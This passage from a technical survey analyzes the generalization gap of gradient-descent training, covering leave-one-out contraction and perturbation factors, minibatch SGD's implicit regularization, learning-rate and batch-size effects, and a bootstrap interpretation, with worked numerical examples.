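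The benchmark tests Takeuchi's formula only indirectly, because it measures gaps in accuracy and the formula predicts gaps in loss. An overconfident network's test loss can grow while its test accuracy stays the same. The diagonal approximation adds further error. The WAIC entry is also approximate, since Nakai and colleagues generated their posterior samples by randomly switching off units or adding noise to the weights.

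On the altered images, the scores varied widely between architectures. For CIFAR-10-C, TIC scored 0.33 with the Network in Network architecture, 0.08 with a ResNet and 0.06 with a simple three-layer network. Takeuchi's derivation assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, so it gives no reason to expect TIC to do better on altered images than on ordinary ones. The trace of the Hessian scored slightly higher than TIC on both altered datasets, so including the gradient variance did not improve the rankings there.

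## The whole training run on reused data

We cannot sum the one-step formula over a full-batch run, because every update after the first starts from parameters that already depend on the training set. Ferenc Huszár raises this objection in his *Notes on "SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error"* and concludes that "the whole argument fails" once training reuses data. The exact formula for a quadratic loss with a common Hessian accounts for this dependence, but neural networks need a different method.

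### The sign of Roberts's correction

To correct for the growing difference between training and test gradients, Roberts writes the change in the gap from one step as

$$\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_{\text{train}}}{n}+\eta\,G_{\text{train}}\cdot(G_{\text{test}}-G_{\text{train}}),$$

where $G_{\text{train}}$ and $G_{\text{test}}$ are the mean gradients on the training and test data.

The second term has the wrong sign. A step along the training gradient lowers the training loss by $\eta|G_{\text{train}}|^2$ and the test loss by $\eta\,G_{\text{train}}\cdot G_{\text{test}}$, so it adds $\eta\,G_{\text{train}}\cdot(G_{\text{train}}-G_{\text{test}})$ to the gap. Roberts's own general formula for one step gives the same sign. Suppose a model has one parameter, with a training gradient of 0.3 and a test gradient of 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The training loss falls by 0.009 and the test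 loss by 0.003, so the gap grows by 0.006, whereas the printed term would make it shrink by that amount.

Even with the sign corrected, the expression is hard to use. For a particular training set, the second term is the whole first-order change, so adding the variance term counts the sampling error twice. If we instead average the gradients over training sets, the second term can vanish even though the dependence remains. For example, suppose we estimate a true mean of 1 with loss $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$, starting from $w=0$ with $\eta=0.1$, and the training average is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. Its variance is then 0.01, the same as for the average of 100 independent draws with variance 1.

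| Steps taken | Training average | Training gradient | Population gradient | Growth of the gap in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −1 | −0.009 |
| 0 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −1 | +0.011 |
| 0 | Mean of both | −1 | −1 | +0.001 |
| 22 | 0.9 | −0.089 | −0.189 | −0.0009 |
| 22 | 1.1 | −0.108 | −0.008 | +0.0011 |
| 22 | Mean of both | −0.098 | −0.098 | +0.0001 |

The average training gradient equals the average population gradient at both times, so a correction based on their difference is zero. The variance term alone would keep the growth at 0.001 per step. The actual growth falls to a tenth of that, because each step shrinks the training gradient but not the sampling error that separates it from the population gradient. A correct calculation has to track the gradient and the sampling error together for each dataset.

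### Fresh data

If a run never repeats an example, the loss on each batch, recorded before the update, is an unbiased estimate of the population loss at the current parameters. The training curve of a one-pass run therefore tracks population loss, apart from noise. This no longer holds in a second pass, because the model has already trained on every example.

The finished model can still have a gap on data it used only once. In the mean-estimation problem with 100 examples of variance 1, one example per step and $\eta=0.1$, each step replaces $w$ with $0.9w+0.1z$. Later steps shrink the weight of earlier examples, so the last example has a weight of 0.1 in the final estimate and the example ten steps earlier has a weight of 0.035. The expected loss on each example is lower than the population loss by exactly that example's weight. Averaged over all 100 examples, the gap is 0.01, and the last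 ten examples account for 65% of it.

### When one pass leaves the training loss higher

Later updates can raise the loss on earlier examples above the population loss. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) constructs convex problems on which one-pass SGD, with a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, reaches a population loss within order $1/\sqrt n$ of the best achievable. The training loss stays above the population loss by an amount that does not shrink with $n$, so the generalization gap (population loss minus training loss) is negative.

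In their construction, each example is a very long string of zeros with very few ones. The main part of the loss is the length of the parameter vector, counting only the positions where the example has a one. A new example has so few ones that this part is close to zero for any parameters chosen without using that example, so the population loss is nearly zero everywhere.

But the strings are so long that at every stage of training, some positions have had a one in all the earlier examples. A second part of the loss records these positions in spare parameters, and its gradient makes SGD move the parameter at one such position by $-\eta$. Later examples almost certainly have a zero there, so no later gradient corrects the move.

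After $n$ steps, $n$ parameters have the value $-\eta$. Example $i$ has ones at the about $n-i$ positions that SGD selected after processing it, so its loss is about $\eta\sqrt{n-i}$. For $\eta=1/\sqrt n$, the loss is close to 1 for the first example and close to 0 for the last, and it averages about two thirds.

The parameters carry information about old examples, so the gradient of a new example can point in a direction specific to those old examples. The one-step formula does not rule this out, because it compares an update's effect on new data only with its effect on the examples in that update, not with its effect on examples from earlier updates.

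These problems differ greatly from ordinary training. The construction by Koren and colleagues needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with $n$, and its loss has kinks where the gradient jumps. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) removes the first limitation by proving a gap of order $\eta\sqrt n$ with a number of parameters roughly proportional to $n$. The kinks matter more, because for smooth convex losses an earlier stability result cited by Koren and colleagues bounds the gap after one pass at order $1/\sqrt n$ for the same learning rate.

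Koren and colleagues prove that, for convex losses at this learning rate, the expected training loss after one pass cannot be below the expected population loss by more than order $1/\sqrt n$, which rules out a large gap of the usual sign. This bound can fail if the average loss is convex but the losses on single examples are not. They build a second problem of this kind, in which each position contributes its squared parameter times −1, 0 or 1. At positions where the training examples happen to have many −1s, large parameters lower the training loss but not the loss on new data. They steer SGD to those positions and obtain a positive gap that does not shrink with $n$, although the population loss is again low.

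### Repeating examples

SGD can reuse examples without overfitting straight away. Koren and colleagues also study SGD that draws $n$ times from the training set with replacement, so some examples repeat and about 37% never appear. Without conditioning on the training set, draw $t$ is a fresh example with probability $1-(t-1)/n$ and a repeat of an earlier draw otherwise. For convex losses, they use this mixture to prove that a weighted average of the parameters along the run, with less weight on later steps, has a population loss within order $1/\sqrt n$ of the best. Its generalization gap is at most of the same order.

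A complete second pass can be much worse. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent* proves that, at the learning rate that is optimal for one pass, the population loss can rise to a constant after just one more. From the second pass onward, the worst-case excess population loss after $T$ steps is of order

$$\frac{1}{\eta T}+\eta\sqrt T .$$

The first term falls as training progresses, and the second grows. After two passes with $\eta=1/\sqrt n$, the second term is $\sqrt2$ whatever the size of the training set. The sum is smallest at a learning rate of $T^{-3/4}$, which is much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$. For 10,000 examples and two passes, the smallest sum is about 0.17, ignoring constant factors, compared with 0.01 for a single pass at its best learning rate. This result again concerns convex losses with kinks. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent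 in Stochastic Convex Optimization* finds that smooth losses overfit at a very different rate.

### Comparing runs with and without an example

Yang and Chaudhari calculate the generalization gap of a particular network, which worst-case analysis does not give. When data is reused, the model already depends on the examples it trains on. To restore independence, they train a second model alongside the one trained on all $n$ examples, from the same starting point but without $z_i$. The second model never depends on $z_i$, so $z_i$ serves as a test example for it throughout training.

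Let $w(t)$ be the parameters of the first model and $w^{-i}(t)$ those of the second. Both follow gradient flow, where the time $t$ corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps. The difference in their losses on $z_i$ is

$$\Delta_i(t)=\ell(w^{-i}(t),z_i)-\ell(w(t),z_i),$$

and $\bar\Delta(t)$ is its average over $i$. Under the conditions given earlier, the expected value of $\bar\Delta$ lies between the expected gaps for $n$ and $n-1$ examples.

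Under gradient flow, a loss changes at a rate equal to minus the inner product of its own gradient and the gradient that drives training. Write $L^{-i}$ for the average loss over the other $n-1$ examples. Then

$$\frac{d\Delta_i}{dt}=-\big[\nabla\ell_i\cdot\nabla L^{-i}\big]_{w^{-i}}+\big[\nabla\ell_i\cdot\nabla L_S\big]_{w}.$$

The two brackets differ in both the parameters and the training set. Adding and subtracting $\nabla\ell_i\cdot\nabla L^{-i}$ at $w$ separates these effects:

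$$\frac{d\Delta_i}{dt}=-\Big(\big[\nabla\ell_i\cdot\nabla L^{-i}\big]_{w^{-i}}-\big[\nabla\ell_i\cdot\nabla L^{-i}\big]_{w}\Big)+\big[\nabla\ell_i\cdot(\nabla L_S-\nabla L^{-i})\big]_{w}.$$

The last bracket is the direct effect of including $z_i$ in the training set. If $g_i$ is the gradient on $z_i$ and $\bar g$ the average training gradient, then $\nabla L_S-\nabla L^{-i}=(g_i-\bar g)/(n-1)$. Averaging the inner product over all examples gives the *perturbation factor*,

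$$\bar\epsilon(t)=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{g_i\cdot(g_i-\bar g)}{n-1}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma(t)}{n-1},$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance of the per-example gradients across the training set. At the starting point, this has an expected value of exactly $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$, the growth rate in the one-step formula. Later, $\hat\Sigma$ depends on how well the model has fitted its own data. A network that fits every training example perfectly has no training gradients left, so the perturbation stops.

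The large parentheses contain the effect of continuing to train both models on the $n-1$ examples they share. Dividing the average of this difference by $\bar\Delta$ gives the *contraction factor* $\bar c(t)$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{d\bar\Delta}{dt}=-\bar c(t)\,\bar\Delta(t)+\bar\epsilon(t),\qquad\bar\Delta(0)=0.$$

The contraction factor is the fraction of the current loss difference that training on the shared examples removes per unit of time. If $\bar\epsilon=0.03$ and $\bar c=2$, a difference of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.07, a difference of 0.01 grows at a rate of 0.01, and both approach 0.015. For a quadratic loss with equal curvature in all directions, the contraction factor is approximately the curvature.

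### Adding up the whole run

The solution of the equation is

$$\bar\Delta(t)=\int_0^t\bar\epsilon(s)\,\exp\!\Big(-\int_s^t\bar c(u)\,du\Big)\,ds .$$

At each time $s$, the perturbation adds a small amount to the loss difference, and the exponential is the share of it that remains at time $t$. Setting the contraction factor to zero would leave the accumulated gradient variance, which also appears in several published bounds.

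Yang and Chaudhari illustrate the difference with a problem that has only two distinct examples. The inputs are perpendicular unit vectors with labels 1 and −1, and a linear model starts from zero and trains on 50 copies of each example. The perturbation factor is $e^{-t}/198$, which adds up to 0.0051 over the whole run. The contraction factor is 98/99. (Yang and Chaudhari print half this value, but the final result is the same.) The loss difference rises to about 0.0019 near $t=1$ and then falls to zero, because a model trained on 49 copies of an example eventually fits its label as well as one trained on 50.

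The expected gap over random datasets is not quite zero, because all 100 draws could be copies of the same example, which happens with probability $2^{-99}$. An estimate that adds up gradient variance without accounting for contraction is off by many orders of magnitude.

In a neural network, contraction depends on the direction in which the two models differ. Let $\delta_i=w^{-i}-w$ be the difference in their parameters, and let $H^{-i}$ be the Hessian of the loss on the shared examples. When $\delta_i$ is small, the contraction for example $i$ is approximately

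$$\frac{g_i\cdot H^{-i}\delta_i}{g_i\cdot\delta_i}+\frac{\nabla L^{-i}\cdot H_i\,\delta_i}{g_i\cdot\delta_i},$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of the loss on $z_i$. The first ratio is a kind of average curvature, weighted towards the directions in which the models differ and the loss on $z_i$ is sensitive. The second depends on the average gradient over the shared examples, which shrinks as the model fits them.

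Yang and Chaudhari measured these quantities in a small fully connected network trained on 50,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. The contraction stayed mostly positive, and most of it came from the first ratio. Contraction and perturbation both declined during training. The trace of the Hessian also fell, and the parameter difference turned increasingly towards directions of low curvature.

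The approximate equation for the difference explains this turn:

$$\frac{d\delta_i}{dt}\approx-H^{-i}\delta_i+\frac1n\big(g_i-\nabla L^{-i}\big).$$

The first term quickly removes differences in steep directions but hardly affects those in flat ones. The second term adds to the difference as long as example $i$ has an unusual gradient. Late in training, the remaining difference therefore lies mostly in flat directions, where further training on the shared examples removes it slowly. The training gradients are also small by then, so training adds little to the gap.

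### The effective Gram matrix

The same solution can be written in terms of the model's errors before training. For squared loss, the error on an example is the prediction minus the target. For other losses, Yang and Chaudhari use the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output as the error. They divide the errors on all $n$ examples by $\sqrt n$ and collect them in a vector $r(t)$, the *residual*.

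A per-example gradient is the gradient of the model's output times the error on that example. The total gradient variance is therefore a quadratic function of the errors, $\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma=r^\top F r$, where the matrix $F$ contains inner products between the output gradients for pairs of examples. Another matrix, the propagator $\Omega(t)$, converts the initial residual into the current one, $r(t)=\Omega(t)r(0)$. Substituting both into the integral gives

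$$\bar\Delta(t)=r(0)^\top K(t)\,r(0),\qquad K(t)=\frac1{n-1}\int_0^t\Omega(s)^\top F(s)\,\Omega(s)\,e^{-\int_s^t\bar c(u)\,du}\,ds .$$

The *effective Gram matrix* $K$ is a weighted average of Gram matrices (tables of inner products) over the run. Each eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of errors across the training examples, and its eigenvalue measures how much fitting that pattern adds to the gap. If the initial errors consist mainly of patterns with small eigenvalues, the final gap is small.

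In the problem with two distinct examples, all copies of an example start with the same error, and the eigenvalues for error patterns of this kind fall to zero during training. The eigenvalues stay positive for patterns that assign different errors to identical inputs. These patterns correspond to label noise, which a model can fit on one copy only by fitting the others worse.

$K$ has no negative eigenvalues, but this does not prove that the loss difference is never negative. The contraction factor has $\bar\Delta$ in its denominator, so the formula fails if the difference crosses zero.

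### How closely the estimates match measured gaps

Yang and Chaudhari trained a fully connected network and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, by full-batch gradient descent on 1,100 images of all ten MNIST digits. They estimated a test loss of 0.47 for the fully connected network, where the measured value was 0.45, and 0.24 for LeNet-5, where it was 0.20.

Other experiments used two-class tasks with 2000 training images. The MNIST task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and the CIFAR-10 task was to tell apart two groups of five classes each. For each row of the table below, Yang and Chaudhari trained one network on all the images and 100 more networks from the same starting point, each with a different set of ten images left out. They left out ten images instead of one to make the estimates less noisy.

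| Network | Task | Training loss | Measured gap | Difference from retraining | Integral estimate | Gram matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.030 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.132 | 0.130 |
| Fully connected | MNIST, random labels | 0.046 | 1.372 | 1.441 | 1.532 | 0.501 |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 0.052 | 0.751 | 0.794 | 0.825 | 0.695 |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10, stopped early | 0.516 | 0.063 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.075 |
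| Wide residual network | CIFAR-10, stopped early | 0.514 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.070 |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10, stopped early | 0.512 | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.017 | 0.024 |

Yang and Chaudhari measured $\bar\Delta$, the difference from retraining, directly on the omitted images. It exceeds the measured gap by 5% to 21%, consistent with the inequality, by which its expected value is greater than the gap.

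The integral estimate combines the measured contraction and perturbation factors. Because the differential equation is an identity, the estimate would equal the difference measured by retraining if the training steps were infinitely small and the numerical integration were exact. The close agreement in most rows is therefore a test of the numerical method rather than of a hypothesis about neural networks. For the transformer, the numerical error is large, and the estimate is less than half the directly measured value.

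The Gram matrix estimate also requires the propagator, which Yang and Chaudhari approximate by multiplying together one matrix per training step. The resulting estimate is close to the measured gap for the fully connected network with real labels, but it is twice the measured gap for the wide residual network.

The agreement looks better when the comparison uses test loss instead of the gap, because 0.51 of each test loss is training loss, which needs no estimate. Yang and Chaudhari list estimated test losses of 0.554 for the residual network and 0.529 for the transformer. The measured value is 0.546 for both, so the errors are at most about 3%. For the gap itself, the same calculations give 0.040 for the residual network, against a measured 0.033, and 0.017 for the transformer, against a measured 0.036.

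The method does track the effect of sample size. When fully connected networks were trained on MNIST until their residuals were equally small, the measured gap was 0.262 with 100 images, 0.147 with 1000 and 0.024 with 10,000, while the Gram matrix estimates were 0.274, 0.153 and 0.030. Between 100 and 1000 images, the gap fell by less than half, whereas a gap proportional to $1/n$ would have fallen tenfold. The explicit factor of $1/(n-1)$ accounts for only part of the dependence on $n$, because contraction and gradient variance also change with it.

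### Random labels

Replacing the MNIST labels with random ones increased the gap from 0.117 to 1.372, although the images, network and final residual were the same. The initial residuals also had nearly the same length, 0.70 and 0.71, so the one-step formula would predict similar initial growth in the gap, and most of the difference must arise later in training.

The effective Gram matrix shows why the gap is larger with random labels. The 5% of its eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues contain 87% of the initial residual with real labels, but only 8% with random labels. The average eigenvalue also rises, from 3.3 to 5.1, but this is a much smaller change than the twelvefold increase in the gap. The gap depends mostly on whether the network can reduce its errors through patterns that many images share. With real labels, training on other odd digits also lowers the loss on an omitted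 odd digit, whereas with random labels the other images carry no information about the omitted image's label.

The numerical estimate from the Gram matrix reproduces only part of this increase. With random labels it gives 0.501, about a third of the measured gap. Using the measured gradient variance in the integral gives 1.532, so the error comes from calculating that variance with the approximate propagator.

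### Explanation without prediction

None of these estimates predicts the gap from a single training run. To measure the contraction factor, Yang and Chaudhari needed the 100 networks that were retrained without some of the data. Evaluating each of those networks on its omitted images gives the loss difference without the equation. A held-out test set would measure the gap with far less computation.

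Although the initial residual is available before training, the Gram matrix formula is not a forecast, because $K$ depends on the whole run, including the labels and the contraction factor. We therefore cannot compute $K$ for one labeling of the images and reuse it for another, as we could with a fixed kernel.

The equation is more useful for finding out why one network has a larger gap than another. The network with the larger gap may have gradients that vary more between examples, it may take longer to fit the examples, or training on the shared examples may remove less of the resulting difference. We can measure the first two causes in a single run, because we can compute the perturbation factor from the training gradients alone. For the third, we could in principle integrate the approximate equation for $\delta_i$ along one run, using Hessian-vector products. Yang and Chaudhari instead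 took the parameter differences from retrained networks, so their experiments do not test whether this calculation would be accurate enough.

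## How minibatches change the gap

The calculations so far have mostly concerned full-batch gradient descent, but most networks are trained with minibatch SGD. The first step adds $\eta\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$ to the expected gap whatever the batch size, because a batch of $B$ training examples shares $B$ examples with the training set, which makes the overlap factor $B/(nB)=1/n$. The two algorithms differ from the second step onward. Roberts calculated the difference and found that SGD drifts, on average, towards parameters where the gradient varies less between examples.

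### Two steps on half the data each

Split the training set into two halves with average gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ and average Hessians $H_1$ and $H_2$, all at the starting parameters. SGD takes one step on the first half and one on the second. The first step changes the gradient on the second half from $g_2$ to $g_2-\eta H_2g_1$, so the total displacement is

$$\Delta_{\text{SGD}}=-\eta(g_1+g_2)+\eta^2H_2g_1+O(\eta^3).$$

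Two full-batch steps give

$$\Delta_{\text{full}}=-2\eta g_S+\eta^2H_Sg_S+O(\eta^3),$$

where $g_S$ and $H_S$ are the averages over both halves. The first-order terms are equal. Averaging SGD's second-order term over the two possible orders of the halves gives $\tfrac12\eta^2(H_2g_1+H_1g_2)$. The full-batch term is a quarter of $\eta^2$ times the sum of all four products, including $H_1g_1$ and $H_2g_2$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

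$$\Delta_{\text{SGD}}-\Delta_{\text{full}}=-\frac{\eta^2}{4}(H_1-H_2)(g_1-g_2)=-\frac{\eta^2}{8}\nabla|g_1-g_2|^2.$$

The products $H_1g_1$ and $H_2g_2$ describe how the gradient on a set of examples changes after an earlier step on the same examples. SGD lacks these products because its second step uses new examples.

Each half has $n/2$ examples, so its gradient has total variance $2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$, and $|g_1-g_2|^2$ has an average of $4\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$ over training sets. SGD therefore moves by an extra $-\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ on average. Two full-batch steps would move by the same extra amount if we added a penalty $R$ to the loss with $2\eta\nabla R=\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, which gives

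$$R=\frac14\cdot\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{n}.$$

The penalty is a quarter of the amount that one step from fresh parameters adds to the gap.

We can check this with the earlier loss $\tfrac12sw^2$, where $s$ is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Starting from $w=1$ with two training examples and $\eta=0.1$, two full-batch steps give an average $w$ of 0.815, and two SGD steps, one on each example, give 0.81. The slope of $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ at $w=1$ is 2, so the formula gives a difference of $\frac{0.01}{4}\cdot2=0.005$, which matches the averages above.

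### Drift and diffusion

SGD's random choice of batches also makes runs spread out, or diffuse, around their average path. Roberts's term is a drift that shifts the average path itself. Many earlier analyses treated the gradient noise as the same at all parameter values. This makes $\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ zero, so the drift could not appear in their results.

For quadratic losses with a common Hessian, such as the coin example, minibatches do not change the expected gap. The gap is a linear function of the parameters, so its expectation depends only on their average. SGD with randomly ordered batches has the same average path as full-batch descent. Minibatch noise raises the training and population losses by equal amounts. In the mean-estimation problem, one pass through 100 examples gave a gap of 0.01, the same value the full-batch formula gives for 100 steps.

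The drift does appear in the earlier model that predicts $abx$, whose minima form a valley along which $ab$ is constant. On the valley floor, $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma=a^2+b^2$, which is 16 at $a=4$, $b=\tfrac14$ but only 2 at $a=b=1$. Full-batch descent stops wherever it reaches the floor. For SGD, let $\rho$ be the batch average of $x(y-abx)$. One step changes $a$ to $a+\eta\rho b$ and $b$ to $b+\eta\rho a$, so

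$$a^2-b^2\;\to\;(a^2-b^2)(1-\eta^2\rho^2).$$

This is exact. On the floor, $\rho^2$ averages about $1/B$, so with $\eta=0.01$ and a batch size of one, the imbalance falls to 37% of its initial value in roughly 10,000 steps.

To leading order, SGD gives the same result whether it draws batches with or without replacement, but the mechanism differs. Without replacement, the average $a$ and $b$ drift. With replacement, they stay the same to order $\eta^2$ within an epoch, but the random steps spread the runs across the valley. This spread adds more to the smaller of $a^2$ and $b^2$ than to the larger, and the gradient steps then return the runs to the valley floor at a more balanced point.

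In this model, SGD can cut the gradient variance by a factor of eight without changing any prediction, which leaves the generalization gap unchanged. Lower gradient variance therefore reduces the final gap only if the fitted function also changes.

### A whole epoch

In practice an epoch, one pass over the training set, has hundreds or thousands of batches. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated the average result of an epoch in which every example appears exactly once. They compared it with gradient flow instead of full-batch descent, and found that SGD stays close to gradient flow on the modified loss

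$$L_S+\frac{\eta}{4}|\nabla L_S|^2+\frac{\eta}{4}\cdot\frac{n-B}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma}{B},$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the gradient covariance across the training set. The middle term comes from taking steps of finite size, and full-batch descent has it too. It cancels from Roberts's comparison. The last term exists only for minibatches.

On average over training sets, the last term equals $\frac{\eta}{4}\left(\frac1B-\frac1n\right)\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$. With $B=n/2$, this is exactly Roberts's penalty, and with $m$ batches per epoch it is $m-1$ times as large. For 50,000 images in batches of 128, the penalty is about 390 times as large as with two half-batches. When $B$ is much smaller than $n$, its size depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, $\eta/B$.

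This effect does not require randomness. Smith and colleagues point out that a run can go through a fixed list of batches in one epoch and through the same list in reverse in the next. To second order in the learning rate, this single deterministic run follows the modified loss.

Their expansion requires $c=\eta m$, the learning rate $\eta$ times the number of steps per epoch $m$, to be small, which they call "an extreme approximation". *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) lists values of $c$ for published training set-ups. They range from about 0.8 to 78 for one CIFAR model and from 4.7 to 470 for ImageNet, and momentum makes them about ten times larger.

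Beneventano therefore allows $c$ times the curvature to be large, and assumes only that the parameters move little during the epoch. He finds that, compared with the same number of full-batch steps, SGD without replacement takes an additional step on a penalty that weights the gradient variance by curvature. When all curvatures are small compared with $1/c$, the weights are equal and the result reduces to that of Smith and colleagues. The penalty is weaker when either the direction of movement or the direction of the variance has high curvature. At $c=78$, variance in a direction of curvature 1 moves the parameters along a flat direction with only about 3% of the full weight.

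| | SGD run | Compared with | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts | two half-batches | two full-batch steps | $\frac{\eta}{4n}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ |
| Smith and colleagues | one epoch, small $c$ | gradient flow | $\frac{\eta}{4}\lvert\nabla L_S\rvert^2$ plus about $\frac{\eta}{4B}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma$ |
| Beneventano | up to one epoch, any $c$ | full-batch steps, or SGD with replacement | gradient variance, mostly in flat directions |

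The formulas also differ in step size. Beneventano's printed value is $\eta/(B-1)$, while the calculation by Smith and colleagues implies $\eta/B$. The difference is below 1% for batches of 128, but Beneventano's expression is infinite for batches of one. Take the loss $\tfrac12sw^2$ with one example at $s=0$ and one at $s=2$, starting from $w=1$. Two single-example SGD steps, one on each example, end at $1-2\eta$, and two full-batch steps end at $(1-\eta)^2$. The difference is $\eta^2$, which is finite and matches the calculation by Smith and colleagues.

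Beneventano treats SGD with replacement as equal on average to full-batch descent, so his penalty describes only the effect added by sampling without replacement. In the model $abx$, this effect is small when $c$ is large, but diffusion across the valley still balances the two parameters at the same rate.

Optimizers that remember earlier gradients have further penalties. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, calculate that momentum with coefficient $\beta$ adds

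$$\frac{\eta\beta}{2(1-\beta)^2}|\nabla L_S|^2+\frac{\eta\beta}{2(1-\beta)(1+\beta)}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma}{B}$$

to the loss. At $\beta=0.9$, the second coefficient is about $2.4\eta/B$, close to the $2.5\eta/B$ that plain SGD would have at ten times the learning rate.

Adam also divides each gradient by a running average of its size, and its memory can have the opposite effect, favoring sharper regions. The settings $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how long Adam remembers the gradient and its size, respectively. Cattaneo and Shigida predict that the two should be close together for large batches, but that $\beta_2$ should be much closer to 1 than $\beta_1$ for small ones. The gradient noise scale, $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/|G|^2$, sets the batch size at which this change occurs. Their language-model experiments agreed qualitatively.

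### Why a larger learning rate can shrink the final gap

The first step's contribution to the gap is proportional to the learning rate. The gap at a minimum, $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}\Sigma)/n$, does not contain the learning rate, so a larger learning rate can change this gap only by changing which minimum the run reaches. Suppose a nearly flat valley connects two minima, P and Q, and the curvature is 1 in every other direction. The training set has 1000 examples, and each batch has 100.

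| Minimum | Training loss | $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ | Final gap | Modified loss at $\eta=0.05$ | Modified loss at $\eta=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.010 | 40 | 0.040 | 0.0145 | 0.0280 |
| Q | 0.020 | 4 | 0.004 | 0.0205 | 0.0218 |

The modified loss here is the training loss plus the minibatch penalty. It is lower at P with the smaller learning rate and lower at Q with the larger one. If $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is 50 at the start, the first step adds 0.01 to the gap with the larger learning rate, compared with 0.0025 with the smaller one. But the larger learning rate favors Q, where the final gap is a tenth of that at P. The population loss is about 0.024 at Q and 0.050 at P, although the training loss is higher at Q.

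Smith and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 6400 epochs at constant learning rates. The learning rate with the best test accuracy was 16 times the one with the best training accuracy. They then added the mean squared minibatch gradient to the loss as an explicit penalty. With a suitable penalty strength, the same learning rate gave the best training and test accuracy. At a small fixed learning rate, the best penalty strength equaled the best learning rate without the penalty, as the formula predicts.

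In the 2022 paper *Studying Generalization Through Data Averaging*, Gomez-Uribe measured the gap itself for a ResNet with 2.8 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10. For each random seed, he pooled the 60,000 images and split them again into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. He varied the learning rate and the batch size, and plotted the results against their ratio $T=\eta/B$, which is called the temperature by analogy with physics.

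With momentum and a learning rate that decayed during training, runs with different batch sizes fell on one curve. At low temperatures, the average gap was close to $a/T+b$, with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted to the data. The training loss there was about a hundredth of the test loss, so the test loss fell along with the gap. The test loss was lowest near $T=0.0002$ (a learning rate of 0.1 with batches of 500) and rose again at higher temperatures. The training loss rose with temperature throughout.

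The formula $a/T+b$ is a fit, and Gomez-Uribe writes that his theory only "inspired" it. It cannot hold as the temperature approaches zero, because the gap would become infinite. For plain SGD, the fit needed an extra exponential factor at higher temperatures, and the best temperature seemed to depend on the batch size. With momentum but no learning-rate decay, results for different batch sizes no longer fell on one curve, and raising the temperature seemed to worsen the test loss even at low temperatures.

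Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, studied the minima that SGD reaches at different temperatures. For two image classifiers, they located a minimum of the training loss and a nearby minimum of the test loss, and measured the curvature along the line between them. Higher temperatures led to lower curvature and a lower test loss at the training minimum. The distance between the two minima grew with temperature in one network and shrank in the other, so the lower curvature was the more consistent cause. The shift between the minima raises the test loss by half the curvature times the squared distance. This quantity also makes up half of Takeuchi's gap. Their theory, like Gomez-Uribe's, attributes the preference for low curvature to diffusion.

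The strength of the drift penalty is also proportional to $\eta/B$, so a curve that depends only on temperature does not distinguish drift from diffusion. To separate the two, Smith and colleagues replaced each SGD step with 16 smaller steps on the same batch. For the same total movement per batch, this leaves the diffusion unchanged to first order but makes the penalty 16 times weaker. With the learning rate tuned for each method, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.5% to 88.8%, although the modified run made 16 times as many updates. This favors an effect of finite step size over diffusion. Smith and colleagues leave open whether oscillations at learning rates close to instability, which their expansion does not describe, also contribute.

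### SGD as a bootstrap

The statistical bootstrap estimates how much a result would change with a different sample by repeatedly drawing from the sample at hand. Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025) propose in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* that differences between minibatches from one training set similarly indicate how much the gradient would differ between training sets. SGD's drift reduces the differences between minibatches.

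They measure dependence on the sample by the "algorithmic variability", the average outer product of the parameter change after replacing one training example. They bound it by two terms that accumulate over the run. The first is the gradient variance across the population. The second is the squared deviation of the gradients on the training examples from the population mean. According to Lan and colleagues, SGD estimates and reduces the first term but not the second.

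The two terms are less distinct than this suggests. If the parameters change little during an epoch, the second term adds up to roughly the gradient variance across the training set, plus the squared error of the mean gradient over that set. A drift that lowers that variance would then reduce most of the second term too.

The link to the gap also has a problem. Lan and colleagues approximate the expected gap as half the trace of the Hessian times the algorithmic variability. For estimating a mean from 100 examples of variance 1, the mean squared change in the estimate from replacing one example is $2/100^2$, so the approximation gives 0.0001, but the true gap is 0.01. Their proof drops a term containing the gradient on a single example, based on the assumption that the *average* training gradient is small. Dropping this term is justified only when the model fits every example almost perfectly.

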